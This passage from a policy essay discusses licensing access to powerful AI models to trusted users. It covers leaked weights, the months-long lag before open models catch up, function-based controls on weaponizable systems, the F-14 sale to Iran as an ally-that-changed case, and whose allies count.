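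The hardest difference to deal with is that models are general-purpose. A missile's end-use certificate can be short because a missile has few uses. Reddie points out that a single model can serve researchers, programmers, intelligence analysts and military planners at once. An ally given a model for logistics can also use it to track its own journalists, and on a classified network the supplier wouldn't see the prompts. Approving a user therefore means approving nearly everything that user might do with the model. The supplier can write limits into the license, but then it faces the same difficulty of telling one task from another.

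It can also be hard to identify the user. Companies build models into sales platforms, programming tools and automated agents, which send requests without a person choosing the model. An employee may be using a controlled model without knowing it, so National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised companies to trace every system that could call one.

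Hosted models are easier to control than missiles in that the developer can see how customers use them, change the filters and close accounts. Zhang treats the publication of weights as the crucial boundary, because a developer loses all of these powers once anyone can download the model. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, agrees that developers lose control at that point and looks for other places where export controls could still work. A sensible licensing system would treat access to a hosted model and a copy of the same model's weights as different exports.

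### How restricted models have leaked

In February 2023, Meta released its LLaMA model to approved researchers. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan, and people worldwide downloaded them. In January 2024, an unfamiliar model called "miqu" appeared online. The head of the French company Mistral confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of a customer with early access. Both developers had vetted the organizations that received the weights, but one person could still leak them.

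The outsiders who got into Mythos through a contractor reached a hosted model, so Anthropic could cut them off. Distillation falls between these cases. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic has repeatedly warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extracted abilities from its models by questioning them systematically. The copy is imperfect, but the developer can't take it back, and a rival that conceals its identity and uses ordinary accounts doesn't need to be on any list of approved users.

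These cases show that the number of approved users matters, but not how often restricted models leak, since a competent spy service would not post its copy online. If each approved organization had a 1% chance per year of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one breach within a year would be 33% with 40 organizations, about the number that first received Mythos Preview, and 78% with 150. The 1% is invented and real organizations differ, but a program that admits enough defenders to be useful will probably leak at some point. Close monitoring of hosted access can keep a leak small, but if the customer has the weights, whoever writes the license has to assume that a leak is permanent.

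### How long a lead lasts

Even without a leak, other developers catch up. Researchers usually measure the lag as the number of months between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model matching it. Zhang cites an older estimate of six months to a year from Epoch AI, a research institute. Epoch has since estimated the lag at about four months, using an index that combines many benchmarks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months for cyber skills. Semafor wrote more loosely in 2026 that the best open models were less than a year behind.

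These figures may understate the gap, because training on well-known benchmarks can make an open model look closer to the leaders than it is in real work. The average also hides fields where the gap is already tiny. In August 2025 OpenAI tested its open model gpt-oss-120b on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and it scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, according to Zhang. Two open Chinese models did about as well.

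A license that keeps a model from a hostile user therefore delays that user's access to similar capabilities, perhaps by half a year. How much the delay helps depends on what the approved users do in the meantime. In cybersecurity, they can fix flaws. Suppose that a new model can find 1,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and that defenders with early access fix a fifth of the remaining flaws each month. If attackers get an equally good model after four months, about 410 flaws will still be open. If it takes them seven months, about 210 will be. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why a three-month difference between two estimates of the lag can matter a great deal.

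This is the best argument for giving defenders access first. It also accounts for the possibility that attackers gain more than defenders when everyone gets a model on the same day. Zhang reports that experts in early polling leaned toward expecting this, at least in the short term. Early access temporarily shifts the balance back toward defenders, provided that the people who maintain the software get it and have the staff to act on what they find. A list of large companies and spy agencies could leave out the small groups of volunteers who maintain some widely used programs.

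The argument does not apply well to planning or targeting. A country can use a four-month lead to build shelters or air defenses, but it has no equivalent of a software patch against a better-planned airstrike. In those fields, a delay mainly gives one's own side an advantage while it lasts. A government may want that advantage very much, but it is a different benefit from making everyone's computers harder to break into.

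Restrictions also hurt approved users and their suppliers. According to IBTimes UK, investors warned during the June shutdown that freezing American models gave Chinese open-source developers time to catch up. The worry is reasonable when the American lead is only a few months and a blunt order can use up several weeks of it, though people with money in AI companies would likely raise it anyway.

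### "The LLM Mirage" and weapons that need no frontier model

Some adversaries don't need to catch up. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy wrongly assumes that the danger of an AI system depends mainly on how much computing power went into it. Ukraine's forces use models with millions of parameters, about a thousandth as many as the smallest large language models have, and run them on cheap boards with roughly a fourteenth of the power of an advanced Nvidia chip. *Zhousidun*, a dataset of Chinese origin, is used to train a model that identifies radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. Neither case would come near a threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

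Gupta and Reddie would base controls on weaponizable functions in any AI system. They consider a system weaponized if it is deliberately used to cause harm, give one side an asymmetric advantage in a conflict, or make such results materially easier to achieve, or if it has the "objective immediate capability" to do so. A small model trained on the right pictures could meet this definition even though a huge chatbot might not. The definition excludes systems that would first need substantial retraining, such as a crop-monitoring model that would have to learn to recognize tanks.

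To apply the definition, they propose benchmarks that test whether a system can perform a dangerous task. Each would specify the data, scoring, operational setting and hardware. A chemical test, for example, would ask a model to design a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make one, whereas existing tests mostly check whether it can answer questions about nerve agents. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation would run the tests. If the tests showed that someone could use mid-range chips to automate the discovery of software flaws, the Commerce Department would have to update its export thresholds.

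Their proposal would improve the hazard rating that a user-based line depends on. It would also fill the gap in OpenAI's frameworks, because a system that gives a smaller force an edge through intelligence analysis or logistics could count as weaponized. Assessors wouldn't have to guess who the user will be. The definition also accepts intent as an alternative to capability, so a mediocre chatbot used by a terrorist would qualify, but before there is a user, an assessor can test only capability.

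Licensing the functions would be much harder than rating them. A license works when a supplier can refuse to sell. If an engineer can train a ship-spotting model on photographs from the internet and run it on a board that anyone can order, there is nobody to license, even if the function has been rated carefully. Gupta and Reddie also acknowledge that developers could train for the benchmarks, and that central testing could become a bottleneck that favors companies with good access to it.

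Controls on frontier models can still be useful despite Gupta and Reddie's examples. A model that recognizes destroyers can't carry out a 32-step attack on a corporate network, and so far the evidence that models can carry out such an attack comes from very large ones. A license for Mythos can reduce the danger from Mythos, even if it has no effect on a drone that steers itself with a tiny model. But Gupta and Reddie do establish that a government can't assume it has dealt with such drones because it controls Mythos.

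### The F-14s and allies who change

In the 1970s the United States sold Iran 80 F-14 fighters, then among the most advanced in the world. The Shah was a close ally, and Iran seemed a useful barrier to the Soviet Union. Seventy-nine had arrived by the 1979 revolution. The new government became an enemy of the United States, flew the aircraft against Iraq throughout the 1980s, and kept some of them in service for more than 40 years. When the US Navy retired its own F-14s, the Pentagon had many of them shredded so that Iran could not obtain the parts.

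An official reviewing the end user in 1974 would have had good reasons to approve the sale. The aircraft was as dangerous in 1978 as in 1980, and only the user had changed. Reviewers therefore have to predict whether a user will remain acceptable for as long as the item works.

Developers can switch off a hosted model, an option aircraft makers lacked. Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours of receiving the June letter. If Iran's F-14s had depended on a server in California, they would have become useless the week the alliance ended. Licenses for hosted models can also be short, such as three months, so a government has to decide at each renewal whether it still trusts the user instead of predicting this decades ahead.

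This reply is strong for ordinary cloud services but weaker for the customers who matter most here, because armed forces want models on their own classified networks, where the models can work without the supplier. If an ally runs its own copy, revoking the license doesn't disable it. The copy would have an advantage over the F-14, since weights don't wear out or need spare parts, though it would fall behind newer models. A supplier also can't take back what a customer has already obtained, such as working exploits, target lists or trained officers.

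The power to switch a model off also worries allies. In June the order cut off British and Japanese users along with everyone else, without warning, because of a dispute between an American company and its own government. A European defense minister could reasonably conclude that their country needs a model nobody else can withdraw. Revocable licenses make the supplier safer, but they also give its allies a reason to build or buy something else, which creates more suppliers outside the system.

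The list of approved users can change without a revolution. The United States set up its tiers of trusted countries in January 2025 and four months later announced that it was abandoning them. In December 2025 it allowed the sale of powerful Nvidia chips to selected Chinese customers in return for a share of the revenue, as Gupta and Reddie recount. Eleven months later, it restricted Chinese companies' remote use of similar chips through data centers abroad, which BIS (2026) described as closing a loophole in existing restrictions. A developer that followed the official list would have had to change how it treated the same customers several times in two years, even though their intentions may not have changed.

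### Who counts as an ally

American developers usually mean the United States and its partners when they speak of allies. A developer in another country could adopt the same rule, rate its models just as honestly, and end up with a different list of allies.

In January 2026 the French armed forces ministry announced an agreement that gives its services access to Mistral's models. Mistral has also worked since 2025 with Helsing, a German company that makes military drones and software. France and the United States share some partners but not all. India, which buys Rafale fighters from France, was not among the 18 destinations for which BIS would have presumed approval in 2025. If Mistral licensed a planning model to the Indian air force, it would be supplying a partner of its own country, as an American developer does when it supplies the Royal Air Force.

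The Chinese state arms maker Norinco showed a military vehicle in February 2025 that can carry out support missions by itself, and said that it used DeepSeek's models, according to Reuters. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so Norinco could have used them without buying anything from the company or telling it. Chinese military researchers have also adapted a version of Meta's LLaMA, whose license prohibited military use. But if DeepSeek built a model as capable as Mythos, withheld it from the public as too dangerous, and gave it to the Chinese navy as a trusted user, an American assessor would probably call this proliferation. A Chinese assessor could say the same about the NSA's access to Mythos.

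A defender of the rule can reply that favoring one's own side is coherent. "Feed your own children first" is a clear rule, even though each family that follows it feeds different children. Governments have special duties to the people they protect, and nobody expects an air force to share its aircraft with the other side for the sake of consistency. A government that openly says "We license this to our allies because they are our allies" gives an honest reason, and its officials can apply that reason to the next customer by checking a list of treaties.

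That reply works for a government, but it changes what a developer can claim. If Anthropic or OpenAI tells the public that its model is safe because only trusted users have it, this reassures people who share its view of who deserves trust, but someone in Tehran has no reason to feel safer because the NSA passed the vetting. The developer can truthfully say that it has made the model less available to terrorists and criminals, whom nearly every government wants to stop, and that it has taken a side in deciding who else gets access. Taking a side may well be right, but a hazard rating can't justify it, because the rating is the same whichever side has the model.

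The rule also works less well when every country follows it. If each country arms its own side with the best models it can get, all of them may face better-armed enemies than if they had all held back. Arms races in aircraft and missiles work the same way. Governments have sometimes limited those races by treaty, though usually only after both sides had built large numbers of the weapons.

The case for giving software maintainers early access depends much less on which country the AI developer is in. A developer in Paris or Beijing that wanted a flaw in Chrome fixed would have to tell Google, as OpenAI did, and Google's fix would then protect Chrome users in every country. The developer chooses maintainers for what they can repair, largely regardless of their nationality.

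A government could try something similar for armies by reviewing their conduct instead of whether they are allies. It could ask whether a force investigates strikes that kill civilians, whether courts can examine its surveillance, and whether it has kept its promises about earlier weapons. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 already requires its members to assess the risk that exported weapons will be used in serious violations of the laws of war. Any country could ask these questions about any other, and honest answers would sometimes exclude an ally. The answers would be much harder to check than an address or a treaty, because the best evidence is often secret and usually held by the army under review.
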